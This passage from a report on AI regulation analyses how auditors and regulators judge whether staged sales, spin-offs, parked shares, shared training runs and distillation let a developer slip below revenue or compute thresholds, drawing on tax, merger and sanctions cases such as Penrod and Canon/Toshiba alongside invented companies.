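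Neither method can rule out that Harrow trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the old model's answers. The comparison of weights would correctly show separate starting points, and the comparison of answers might or might not reveal a resemblance. The auditor would have to examine the training data and ask where each large dataset came from and when Harrow acquired it. Wexley's usage logs could also help. A billion answers of 500 words each would make a substantial training set, and a customer who requested that many would be easy to spot. But the logs would not show answers that Harrow generated on its own chips from the copy it said it had deleted.

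## Deciding whether separate steps belong to one plan

An auditor may find that each of Harrow's transfers was real, and also find a January 2027 board paper in which Harrow and Calder arranged them all in advance.

Proving that the steps belong to one plan often doesn't change the result, because the revenue test applies regardless of intent. A plan matters most when a later step reverses an earlier one. If the paper also shows that Harrow would buy back the medical company in 2030, a regulator could treat the spin-off and the repurchase as one transaction and argue that Harrow never gave up the business.

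Whether steps belong to one plan can also matter when a duty depends on the size of a single change. For example, developers must renew New York's ownership statement after a material change. An investor that sells 40% of a developer in eight sales of 5% might call each sale immaterial, but the eight together are clearly material.

### Three tests from American tax law

American courts may treat separate steps as one transaction under the step transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may ignore the stops, but courts have not agreed on when to do so. The United States Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987) describes three tests for deciding.

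Under the **binding commitment** test, a court treats the steps as one plan if the parties were already legally bound to take the later steps when they took the first. This makes the result easy to predict, but the parties can avoid it by leaving the promise out of the contract. Courts seldom use the test, according to The Tax Adviser.

The **end result** test combines steps that the parties intended from the outset as parts of a single transaction. It is the broadest test, but it requires a court to establish what the parties intended.

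Under the **interdependence** test, a court asks whether one step would have been "fruitless" without the others. The Tax Court considered this a variation on the end result test, because a judge may need to know what the parties wanted before deciding whether a step was pointless.

Suppose Calder sells its 40% of Harrow to one investor, Pell, instead of to ten funds. Pell buys 15% in January 2027, 15% in September 2027 and 10% in June 2028. Harrow's charter gives any holder of 30% two board seats, and Pell's files show that it overpaid for the first 15% only because it expected to reach 30%. It pays an ordinary price for the last 10%, which would have made sense as a separate purchase. No contract obliges Calder or Pell to go beyond the first sale, but both companies' papers from December 2026 set out all three.

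| Test | Sales it joins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | None | After January, either company could have stopped. |
| Interdependence | January and September | Without the second sale, Pell would have overpaid for nothing. The June sale made sense alone. |
| End result | All three | Both companies intended the whole series from the start. |

Small changes in the facts would change these answers. If the January contract had obliged Pell to buy the September shares, the January and September sales would belong to one plan under all three tests. If Pell had first thought of buying the last 10% in spring 2028, after Harrow's profits rose, the June sale would be separate from the others under every test.

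The interdependence test is harder to apply to Harrow's original steps. Harrow needs both steps to leave the large category, because it would have revenue of $580 million without the spin-off, and Calder's $3 billion would also count if Calder didn't sell. But each step also makes sense alone as a business deal, since the sale gives Calder cash and the spin-off gives the medical company managers who work only for it. A court would have to decide which purpose counts, so a regulator that relied on this test would still want the board paper.

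### Two groups that sold restaurants to McDonald's

In May 1975, Jack Penrod, two brothers and a brother-in-law exchanged their McDonald's restaurants in Florida for shares in McDonald's. They sold 90% of the shares eight months later. The tax authority argued that the exchange and the sale were one plan to turn the restaurants into cash, which would have made the gain on the exchange taxable immediately.

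The United States Tax Court disagreed. McDonald's had proposed the deal, and Penrod had never asked for cash. The family could have demanded in August that McDonald's register the shares for sale, but didn't. In October Penrod's representative told a bank that he would keep about $2 million of the shares as security for a loan. The family took steps to sell only in November, when the price had risen from about $44 to $58. Relations with McDonald's had also soured by then. Penrod had been planning a rival restaurant chain since 1974, which gave him a reason to want cash, but his notes showed that he thought he could start it with $1.5 million.

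Another group of restaurant owners had made a similar exchange with McDonald's in April 1973 and sold nearly all their shares six months later. The Tax Court treated those steps as separate too, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1982. This group had insisted on cash in earlier talks and accepted shares only when McDonald's agreed to include them in a planned public sale. The appeals court concluded that the owners would not have agreed to the merger without that guarantee.

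Neither group had a binding commitment to sell, and the intervals differed by only about two months. The courts reached different results because the owners had wanted different things before the first step. An auditor of Calder should therefore start with the negotiations, including any that failed.

A promise can link separate steps into one plan even if it isn't in the contract. In a 1946 deal that the Tax Court discusses, the buyers assured the sellers that their new shares would be sold to the public within about 30 days. The 35-page agreement didn't mention this assurance, and delays meant that the sellers didn't sell until August, but the court still treated the steps as one plan.

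The tax authority wanted to join the steps in Penrod's case and to keep them separate in the other case. A company may also gain from joining them. Calder could argue that its control of Harrow ended with the first sale to Pell because the later sales were already settled by then. The two companies might then stop being affiliates a year earlier. A regulator should apply the same test whichever side benefits.

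*Cal-Maine Foods, Inc. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* is closer to a threshold case than *Penrod*, which concerned the tax on an exchange of shares. Two companies had to change their accounting method unless they qualified as family corporations. To make them qualify, Cal-Maine arranged loans so that its president could buy half of its preferred shares from an unrelated company. Cal-Maine later bought back more than half of the shares the president had bought. The court refused to treat the purchase and the buyback as a single transaction. A regulator therefore can't assume that a court will combine steps just because a company took them to fit an exemption.

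### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

The fullest public record of an authority treating several real steps as one comes from Toshiba's sale of its medical subsidiary, Toshiba Medical Systems (TMSC). In July 2015 Toshiba revealed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. It feared that its accounts for the year to 31 March 2016 would show debts greater than its assets, so it put TMSC up for sale. Several merger authorities would have to approve the buyer, and Toshiba could not wait for them.

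Toshiba first proposed selling just under 20% of the shares immediately, taking the whole price in advance and keeping the remaining shares until the authorities approved the deal. If they did not approve it, Toshiba would refund most of the money. On 4 March 2016 Canon offered an arrangement in which Toshiba would never have to give the money back.

The arrangement for Canon to buy TMSC from Toshiba depended on a new company, MS Holding, which the parties' lawyers set up on 8 March with about $300 of capital. A lawyer, an accountant and a business executive owned it. Toshiba then divided TMSC into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options over almost 135 million further shares. On 17 March, MS Holding bought the voting shares for about €800, and Canon bought the non-voting share for about €40 and the options for €5.28 billion. Canon exercised the options on 19 December, after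 the last authority had approved, and TMSC bought out MS Holding for about €300,000, a price fixed in advance.

*EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* (Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues, 2022) describes this as MS Holding buying 95% of the shares and Canon 5%. That is correct for the 21 shares that existed in March, but after Canon exercised its options, MS Holding's 20 shares were a tiny fraction of one per cent of the total.

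#### The European decision

EU law forbids companies to carry out a large merger before notifying the European Commission and receiving its approval. Canon notified the Commission of an acquisition in August 2016, and the Commission cleared it in September without finding any competition problem. Canon argued that it had complied because it gained control only in December. In *Case M.8179* (2019), the Commission nonetheless found that Canon had been at least negligent, and fined it €14 million for failing to notify in time and another €14 million for starting the acquisition before approval.

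The European Commission decided whether the March and December steps were one transaction by asking whether the companies would have made each deal on its own. This is close to the American interdependence test. MS Holding's contract took effect only if Canon's did, and Toshiba would very probably not have sold the voting shares in a €5.28 billion company for €800 without Canon's deal.

Canon's best argument was that the Commission's reasoning would apply to anyone who buys an option on a controlling stake. The Commission replied that the buyer of a genuine option pays a small premium, then decides later whether to pay for the shares. Canon had already paid the full value, and the Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) puts the cost of exercising all 100 options at about one dollar. Canon's only real decision left was whether to keep TMSC or choose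 another buyer if an authority refused approval.

Canon also pointed out that its advisers, not Canon, had helped set up MS Holding, and that it had corrected only a typing error in MS Holding's purchase contract. The Commission considered it enough that Canon had proposed the structure and had the chance to comment. An auditor should expect the same defence from a seller whose lawyers chose the buyer's directors.

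The EU's General Court upheld the fines in May 2022. According to the court's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (2022), a company either has control or doesn't, but it can take steps that contribute to a change of control before the change happens. Jourdan and colleagues call this far-reaching, because Canon never interfered in TMSC's business before approval. That is a reasonable objection to punishing the first step, but a weaker one to the finding that the steps belonged together, for which the evidence was very strong.

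A step can belong to a plan and still not count towards its result. In an earlier case, KPMG Denmark ended its cooperation with the international KPMG network because it was merging with Ernst & Young. The EU's Court of Justice held that ending the cooperation did not begin the merger, because it gave Ernst & Young no influence over KPMG Denmark. Similarly, Harrow's transfer of chips to Tarn does not help bring Harrow below $500 million, even if the board paper lists the transfer.

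#### The American settlement

The American complaint concentrated on who really owned TMSC after 17 March. The Department of Justice looked at who would gain or lose as the company's value changed, who decided how to vote the shares and who could dispose of them. MS Holding would receive the same amount however TMSC performed. An independent owner in that position would have taken as much money out of TMSC as it could before Canon took over, but MS Holding paid itself only a small part of the profits.

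The government asked for at least $6.36 million from each company and settled for $2.5 million from each, without an admission. According to Hogan Lovells' *"Devices for avoidance" don't avoid HSR penalties* (2019), the authorities often penalise only the buyer. Here the seller paid too. The penalties were small compared with the deal's price. The European fine was about 0.5% of it, and Toshiba had received its money on time.

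#### Parked shares in a sale

The Commission calls a business "parked" when an interim buyer holds it for the eventual owner. A seller can park shares too. Calder could transfer its last 30% of Harrow to a company like MS Holding, keep the right to decide who eventually gets the shares, and tell a regulator that it owns none of Harrow. The regulator would again have to ask whether the interim holder would have made the deal by itself. Unlike Canon, which bore the risk before it had the votes, Calder would keep the risk after giving them up.

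This would be suspicious even if the interim holder voted independently, because it would hold the shares only until a further transfer. If the shares were going back to Calder, a regulator could argue that Calder had never given up its stake, but if they were going to an unrelated buyer, the parking would affect only the date of Calder's exit.

Toshiba's sale of TMSC shows why it matters where the steps end. Toshiba used an artificial structure to get TMSC out of its accounts by a particular date, but it gave up every interest in the company and never took it back. Its disposal was therefore real, even though the same transaction was a premature purchase by Canon.

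### Rules that rely less on intent

Proving what a board intended is slow, so some laws use simpler facts. In its long-standing form, Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats certain purchases between the same parties within two years as one merger, dated from the last purchase, without requiring proof of a plan. A similar rule would combine Pell's three purchases, which took 17 months, but it would not combine sales to ten unrelated funds, and Pell could avoid it by waiting until the two years had passed.

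American premerger law has no such window. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010), officials disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the filing duty, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Officials must still prove that purpose, but the sequence of deals can supply the proof, with little need for an internal memo. In one of the rule's examples, a company sells 20 hardware stores to the same buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, completed on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million filing threshold, but together they total $60 million.

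American tax law has a presumption for spin-offs. A company can normally give a division's shares to its shareholders without paying tax on the gain, but section 355(e) of the tax code withdraws that benefit if the spin-off is part of a plan for someone to acquire half or more of either company. In its long-standing form, the section presumes a plan if the acquisition happens within two years before or after the spin-off, and the company has to prove otherwise. Calder's sale of 40% of Harrow came eight months before the spin-off, well inside that window, but 40% is too little to trigger the presumption. (An auditor should check the current text of section 355(e) and Article 5(2) before relying on either.)

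The three state AI laws appear to have no equivalent to any of these rules. New York and Illinois can treat people who act in concert as one person, but that doesn't combine separate steps into one plan. The closest match is California's compute count, which includes later fine-tuning regardless of the developer's intent, but California has no similar rule for sales of shares or divisions.

A legislature could borrow the tax presumption but apply it only to reversals, not permanent sales. If a developer or investor regained within two years what it had given up, the law would presume that it had planned to do so, and the company could offer evidence to the contrary. New York's office has broad power to make rules, but a presumption that decides who owes the heavier duties goes much further than a new form, so a court might expect the legislature, rather than the office, to adopt it.

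### Evidence of a plan, and ordinary reasons for selling in stages

| Evidence | What would suggest one plan | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers | A paper from before the first step lists the later ones, with dates | The board considered several options and had not chosen one |
| Advisers' slides | A bank or law firm calculated ownership and revenue after each stage | The adviser was pitching an idea that the client later rejected |
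| Financing | The borrower can repay a loan only if every stage happens | The lender asked for a forecast, and the borrower has other money |
| Options signed in advance | The holder has already paid nearly the full price | The holder still has a real choice and would have to pay for the shares |
| Dates | Stages fall just before the day on which a law measures something | The company's financial year ends on the same day |

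In Canon's case, documents from both sides agreed. In its bid letter, Canon proposed a company that would exist only to hold the votes. In slides from five days later, Toshiba's management praised the bid as the only one that didn't need merger approval first, and warned that its complexity might attract attention. In emails, lawyers recorded the assumption that MS Holding's owners would not exercise their shareholder rights.

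What people did between the steps also suggested a single plan. In August 2016, four months before Canon gained control of TMSC, TMSC was considering an acquisition of its own, and a draft script for its managers included the hope that the head of Canon would approve. An auditor of Harrow could likewise look for decisions that its managers cleared with Pell before Pell had bought enough shares to matter.

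A set of options is weak evidence of a single plan if the holder can exercise them separately. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* (2010), a family sold land under three options. The court treated the sales as separate because the buyer could exercise any one of the options alone, depending on how much money Congress provided.

Auditors should also look for documents whose writers assumed the next step wouldn't happen. Penrod's loan terms were good evidence because they required him to keep shares that the tax authority said he had always meant to sell. If Harrow's managers drew up a budget in February 2027 that still included the medical division's revenue for 2028, they probably had not yet decided on the spin-off. The auditor would have to check that the managers used the budget, since a company could prepare one for show.

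Companies have many ordinary reasons to sell in stages:

- **Market capacity.** A large sale can push down the price. If investors trade $100 million of a company's shares a day and a seller keeps to a tenth of that, a $2 billion stake takes 200 trading days to sell.
- **Tax.** Spreading a gain over several years can reduce the tax or delay it.
- **Lock-ups.** After a company lists on a stock exchange, its existing shareholders have often promised not to sell for some months, and many sell soon after the promise expires.
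- **Approvals.** One authority may approve part of a deal months before another approves the rest.

A good reason for selling in stages doesn't rule out a single plan. An investor that sells its stake in three parts because the market can't absorb it all at once has a single plan and may have nothing to hide. The auditor should check whether the reason explains the dates and amounts the seller chose. If a seller cites market capacity but stops selling for four months, then sells the last part on 30 December, it needs another explanation for the pause.

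Before relying on a suspicious date, the auditor should work out which date would have helped the company most. Harrow spun off its medical division at the end of September 2027. The division earns $15 million a month, so a spin-off three months earlier would have reduced Harrow's 2027 revenue to $490 million and taken it out of the large category a year sooner, provided neither Calder nor the medical company counted as an affiliate. Once Harrow had missed that date, it could have kept the division until the end of June 2028 and still left the category on 1 January 2029. September is a poor choice for a company that cares only about the threshold, so the date alone is evidence against a plan to avoid the law. Harrow's draft timetables would show whether it had planned an earlier date and fallen behind.

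## Adding up stakes, revenue and compute across related companies

Harrow leaves the large category in January 2029 only if neither Calder's revenue nor the medical company's counts toward Harrow's total. That depends on the aggregation rule, which determines whose stakes, revenue or compute a regulator adds together before comparing the total with a threshold. Regulators who agree on every fact can still reach different results if they apply different aggregation rules.

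Two more invented companies show how much the choice matters. Developer A earned $420 million last year, and B, a unit that A spun off, earned $160 million. A kept 19% of B, the family investment company of A's founder owns 17%, and a trust whose trustee A appoints owns 16%. Together the three hold 52% of B, and scattered investors own the rest. Before the split, A trained a model with 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. B then took a copy of the weights and continued the training with the same amount again. Counted separately, each company is below both $500 million in revenue and 10^26 FLOP, but their combined totals of $580 million and about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP are above both thresholds.

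### Adding up stakes

The simplest rule counts two companies together only if one holder owns more than 50%. Anyone with a reliable share register can apply it, but A's 19% stake falls well short of that threshold, even if the other holders are friendly to A.

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule adds together the stakes held by sanctioned persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, modelled its Affiliates Rule on it. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that Americans need a licence to supply, and the Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. For example, the rule covers a company if one listed party owns 30% and another owns 20%, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*.

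The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of early December 2026. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on 5 November BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

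The rule can cover companies far down an ownership chain. In an example from Kharon, two listed parties own 35% and 15% of company C, which owns 50% of company D. C is restricted because the two stakes add up to 50%, and D is restricted because C owns half of it, although the listed parties' economic share of D is only 25%. But if the listed parties owned 49% of C, and C owned all of D, neither company would be restricted, even though the listed parties' economic share of D would be 49%. Listed parties that together own 50% of C could therefore take both companies outside the rule by selling one percentage point of C.

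This method adds holders together because they are on a list, whether or not they have any connection, so a regulator who applied it to A and B might not get the expected 52%. It counts two listed strangers together but leaves out a listed person's unlisted spouse. If only A were on the list, the total would be 19%. A's power to choose the trustee wouldn't bring in the trust's 16%, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. The state AI laws have no list of suspect shareholders, so a legislature that borrowed the method would have to define which holders count as connected to a developer. These might include relatives of the people who run the developer, trustees it appoints and buyers it financed.

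An AI regulator could easily adopt one part of the export rule. An exporter that knows a listed party owns some of a foreign company must find out how much, and must get a licence if it cannot. Crowell & Moring advise that this duty applies even during the suspension. The AI regulator could similarly count a company as an affiliate until the developer showed who owned it.

### Control by any means

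The state AI laws define an affiliate by control, whatever its source, but don't define "control". American securities regulations have a nearly identical definition of "affiliate". Their long-standing definition of control is the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or any other means. A court could well borrow that definition, and would then have to look at how B's shareholders vote.

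A has 19% of the votes, or 35% if the trustee votes as A wants. A trustee whom A can dismiss at any time is more likely to do so than one whom A appointed for life. Suppose holders of 60% of the scattered shares usually vote, casting 28.8% of the company's total votes. If the trustee sides with A and the family abstains, A has 35 of the 63.8 percentage points cast, or 55%, and wins even if everyone else opposes it. If the family votes against A too, A's share falls to 43% and it loses.

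The founder's own position may settle the matter. If the founder controls A and directs the family company, the founder controls the full 52% of B, and A and B are affiliates because the same person controls both. If the founder sold their stake in A years ago, the family is just another investor in B.

New York and Illinois define "person" to include a group acting in concert. If A, the family and the trustee coordinate their votes, a regulator there could also argue that they are a single person who controls B. California's definitions don't list such groups, so a regulator there would have to show that A or the founder has control.

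| Rule | Share of B that counts | Revenue to compare with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| One holder above 50% | 19% | $420 million for A, $160 million for B |
| Sanctions method, with only A on the list | 19% | The same |
| Sanctions method, with all three holders on the list | 52% | $580 million |
| Control, in California | 35%, or 52% if the founder directs A and the family company | $580 million if this amounts to control |
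| Control, in New York and Illinois | 52% if the three act in concert | $580 million |

#### Large investors

The same definition could add a major investor's revenue to a developer's total. It would not make the investor a frontier developer, so the duties would still fall on the company that trained the model. This makes no difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, since each earns far more than $500 million by itself, but it matters for a young developer with an expensive model and few customers. Suppose such a developer earns $40 million and a cloud provider with revenue of $3 billion owns 30% of it. The total is $3.04 billion if the provider has control but $40 million if it has only influence, because the laws don't count revenue in proportion to a stake.

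A large minority stake probably does not establish control by itself. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but not control, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The case for control is much stronger if the investor also appoints most of the board, or if the developer cannot operate without the investor's chips and needs the investor to approve its plans before it can get them.

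### One model trained by two companies

Under the state laws, revenue matters only if a company is already a frontier developer, which depends on compute. California's compute count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. This works well when one company does everything, but it is less clear what happens when B continues A's work. The statute refers to modifications that the developer itself makes, and its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. An auditor should check both phrases in the official code, because the result for A and B depends on them.

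Companies A and B each used 6.8 × 10^25 operations, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. The rule on affiliates doesn't change this, because it adds up revenue and not compute.

A regulator could answer that B's finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations to train, whoever performed them, and that B completed the training. This reading fits the law's purpose better, since splitting the work doesn't make the model less capable. But a court might hesitate to penalize B for operations another company performed. A might also be covered, because the definition includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. If A's budget from before the spin-off already included B's half of the training, A arguably began a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations and left B to finish it. That argument fails if B thought of continuing the training only after the spin-off. No court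 has decided the point.

In New York and Illinois, a regulator could treat A and B as one person if they acted in concert. That person would have used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and earned $580 million, making it a large frontier developer. Good evidence that they acted in concert would be an agreement for A to hand over the weights at a set point and for B to continue with the same data and training schedule.

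#### The European rules

European law puts the duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model. This includes work another company does on the provider's behalf.

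A's first 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP already exceeds the European threshold of 10^25, so A is in scope before B does anything. If B then trains the model on A's behalf, A is responsible for the result. If B acts for itself, it becomes the provider of a modified model once its training exceeds a third of the original compute. A third of A's total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and B used three times that. B would have to notify the Commission and manage the modified model's systemic risks, but it would have to document only its own changes.

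A's 19% stake plays no part in this test. An auditor would instead look at who ordered and paid for the extra training. The guidelines also name control of the weights as a potentially important factor in deciding who made a modification. (A could avoid being the provider if it supplied the model outside Europe and clearly ruled out European use. A company that built the model into a product and sold it in Europe anyway would then be the provider.)

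The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gives the one-third figure and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For A's model that is about a seventh of the normal limit, so B has good reason to ask A for the compute figure.

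Several companies could each stay below the limit by modifying a model in turn. Suppose four companies each add 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to A's model this way. The total rises from 6.8 × 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^26, but none of the four has used a third of the original amount. A would be responsible for the whole model if the four were working for it. If they were independent, the Commission could still argue that one of them had changed the model significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It would have to show this from the model's capabilities or risks, which is harder than checking how much compute each company used.

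#### Weights and answers from an older model

B could instead train a new model from scratch on answers from A's model, a technique called distillation. Under the European guidelines, B would then count the operations needed to generate the answers, including any it discarded, but not the compute A used to train its model. If the answers were publicly available, B wouldn't have to count the operations that generated them either. For a model with 500 billion parameters, generating a trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, less than a sixtieth of the compute A used for training.

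Casper and colleagues would count the older model's training too. They criticise the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reported figure of less than $6 million for its V3 model because it left out the cost of the more powerful model V3 had learned from. Under their approach, B's total would be 1.4 × 10^26 whether it used A's weights or A's answers, as long as it got them under an agreement. If A had published the weights and an unrelated company had downloaded them, that company would count only its own 6.8 × 10^25. A and B couldn't use publication to lower B's total if they had a contract to develop the model together, because they would then count as one developer, but an unwritten understanding would be harder to detect.

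Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count later fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Using published data on how a model's error falls as its training grows, they estimate that the smallest improvement an observer can confidently distinguish from chance is about 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute. The 15% limit determines whether the extra operations are added to the total, while the European one-third limit determines whether the company that performed them becomes responsible for the model. For distilled models, they suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold, so a regulator might treat a model that used 2 × 10^25 operations as though it had used as much as 2 × 10^26.

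A similar rule can miss a case like this one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but apparently only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26. B used more than twice the required amount for fine-tuning, but A's model was too small to qualify as the starting model.

| Rule | A | B |
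|---|---|---|
| California, counting only each company's own operations | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| California, counting all the operations behind the model | Out of scope, unless it initiated the whole run | Frontier developer, and a large one if A is its affiliate |
| New York and Illinois, if A and B acted in concert | Large frontier developer, jointly with B | Large frontier developer, jointly with A |
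| European guidelines, if B acted for itself | Provider of the original model | Provider of the modified model |
| European guidelines, if B acted for A | Provider of the whole model | Not a provider |
| Casper and colleagues' count, with a threshold of 10^26 | Below, unless A and B are formal partners | Above |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule, with a threshold of 10^26 | Below | Above |
| SB 1047 | Out of scope | Out of scope |

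Some of these results leave little room for error. The European guidelines allow an estimate to be off by up to 30% of the figure the developer reports, which doesn't matter when a model is several times above the threshold. But A and B could each report as little as about 5.2 × 10^25, for a combined total of about 1.05 × 10^26. That is barely above the American threshold, and a slightly larger error would put the total below it. A regulator in California or New York would therefore need logs from both companies.

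### Regulating companies by what they spend

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding most of these calculations by regulating companies based on their total spending on AI research and development, regardless of the compute used for any one model. Its sample rule, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, covers a company that spent more than that in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

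Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was much smaller than the leading models of the time but better than many of them at mathematics and programming, and models like it improve further when they have more computing power to work out each answer. They also list questions about how to count training compute that lawmakers could answer in several ways, such as whether to include a failed run that the developer restarts from a checkpoint. Each answer gives developers a new way to stay just below the threshold. Some dangers don't come from any single model. For example, a developer with weak security might lose an important algorithm to a foreign government.

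A spending rule would catch several reductions that a compute threshold misses. A developer that trained two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each would have to count the cost of both. Switching from ordinary training to distillation would do little to avoid the rule, because both cost money. A developer that sold its only large model but kept its research teams working at the same rate would still be covered. Planned spending would also count, so the rule would apply to a sudden increase without the year's delay that the revenue test allows.

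As written, the sample rule would not catch A and B. Suppose A spends $650 million a year on AI research and B spends $400 million. Together they spend $1.05 billion, but the rule applies to "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with companies that divide themselves in bad faith. A court can "pierce the veil", which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. In labour law, courts can treat related companies as one employer if they share operations, management and ownership, and banking law has its own tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to evade the rule would be obvious.

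They are probably right that people would notice, but a regulator also needs the legal power to add the two companies together. Courts pierce the veil only in exceptional cases, usually when the owners have abused the company's separate existence. B has outside investors and sells its own products, so it would be a poor candidate. The labour-law test suits A and B better, but an AI regulator could not be sure that a court would apply it. It would be safer for the definition to include affiliates and companies acting in concert, and Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to "related entities acting in concert" in their conclusion.

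Other reductions would escape even with that change:

- A cloud company could give a developer chip time in exchange for shares. The developer would spend no cash, so the law would have to put a value on the chips.
- A developer could spread a $1.8 billion project evenly over two calendar years and never spend more than $1 billion in either.
- A company that bought a finished model and only ran it would do little research, however dangerous the model was.
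- A small developer might build a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would cover too little if such capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider combining a spending test with a compute test. If a law covers companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations *and* spend $1 billion, a developer can escape the law by cutting its spending. If the law says "or", a developer that has trained such a model stays covered whatever it spends. The heavier duties in the three state laws apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a fall in revenue is enough to end them.

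### Passive investors and independent customers

The main objection to broad aggregation is that it counts companies with no part in any attempt to avoid the law. Suppose an investment firm controls both A and a supermarket chain with revenue of $2 billion. The chain is A's affiliate under all three state laws, so A's total is at least $2.42 billion, although the chain has nothing to do with AI. Including the chain's revenue is defensible if the revenue test is meant to spare companies that can't afford to comply, because a wealthy owner can pay for its subsidiary's compliance. This argument is weaker if the firm holds the two companies in separate funds with different investors and cannot use one company's money for the other.

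Adding up stakes without requiring a connection between the holders could wrongly group competing companies together. Index funds and pension funds own parts of most large listed companies. If the same 20 institutions together owned 52% of each of two competing developers, adding up their stakes would make the developers count as related companies, even if the institutions had never discussed their votes with one another.

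Counting revenue in proportion to ownership would soften the effect on investors, but regulators or auditors would then have to check every small sale near the threshold. Counting 19% of B's revenue would bring A's total to about $450 million. Counting the 52% that all three holders own together would bring it to about $503 million, and A would fall below the threshold if they sold just over two percentage points of B to an unrelated buyer.

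Rules on compute should avoid giving a developer's duties to customers who only fine-tune a model. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, on one website at the end of 2024. If everyone who modified a large model had to count its original compute as their own, a hospital that fine-tuned one on its own records would have the same duties as the developer. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, so a limit of either 15% or one-third would exempt the hospital and nearly everyone else who isn't retraining the model on a large scale. A customer that exceeded the limit would deserve a closer look, especially if the developer was paying for the chips.

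For shareholdings, a law could count only the stakes of holders who have an agreement with the developer, take its instructions or share a decision-maker with it. An investor could prove it was passive by showing that it appoints no directors, has no vetoes beyond those that protect its money, and supplies nothing the developer would struggle to replace. Under this rule, the trust's 16% of B would count with A's 19% if A could replace a trustee who disobeyed it. The family's 17% would count if the founder still ran A, and the scattered investors' 48% would not count.

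## Reaching a finding when the evidence is mixed

When Harrow claims in January 2029 that it has left the large category, the auditor's file may contain evidence for and against the claim. Suppose all ten funds paid Calder a fair price for their 4% stakes. Six of them used their own money and have since voted against Calder on something important. Calder lent two others 90% of the price, with the shares as the only security, and both have always voted with it. The last two won't say where their money came from. The regulator has to decide from this file whether Calder still controls Harrow. If it does, Calder's $3 billion is added to Harrow's revenue.

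When the evidence is mixed, the finding may depend on who has the burden of proof. The three state AI laws don't appear to set a special burden, so an attorney general who sued Harrow would ordinarily have to show that Calder more likely than not had control. But Harrow, Calder and the funds hold nearly all the documents, and a regulator with the burden of proof will lose whenever they produce too little. If Harrow had the burden instead, it would have to prove that Calder didn't have control, and an honest company could fail to do so because two shareholders wouldn't cooperate.

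### Fixed lines and judgement

The burden of proof matters much less when control is defined by a fixed ownership threshold, because both sides can usually read the answer from the share register. The finding then depends on where the threshold is set. If control begins above 50%, Calder doesn't control Harrow even if all four doubtful funds are its fronts, since its total stake would be only 46%. American banking law treats 25% of any class of voting shares as control. Under that threshold, Calder's own 30% would be enough for control, and nobody would need to ask about the loans.

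If the test for control is fixed, investors can also arrange their holdings to avoid meeting it. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2019) notes that investors who want to avoid the duties of a bank's owner typically structure their holdings to stay outside the statutory definition of control.

A regulator that judges all the circumstances can consider the loans, the votes and the silence of the last two funds. This approach is harder to plan around, but Calder can't know before it sells whether the sale will be enough, and two careful regulators could reach different findings from the same file.

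### The dispute over the 2026 sanctions advisory

OFAC keeps its 50 Percent Rule as a fixed threshold, but under its March 2026 advisory on sham transactions it now also looks past legal form and considers all the circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether the two methods are compatible.

The Treasury argues that an ownership percentage is only as reliable as the register behind it. In one of OFAC's examples, a sanctioned oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust whose only beneficiary was his wife, and kept flying in it. On paper he owned none of the jet, so a test based only on ownership percentage would have missed him. OFAC adds that it doesn't want to disturb good-faith dealings in property that a sanctioned person has really given up. Freshfields' *OFAC Focuses on “Sham Transactions,” Warns Companies to Examine Ownership Structures* (2026) presents the advisory as building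 on the old rule, which already required companies to check that a sale had truly happened.

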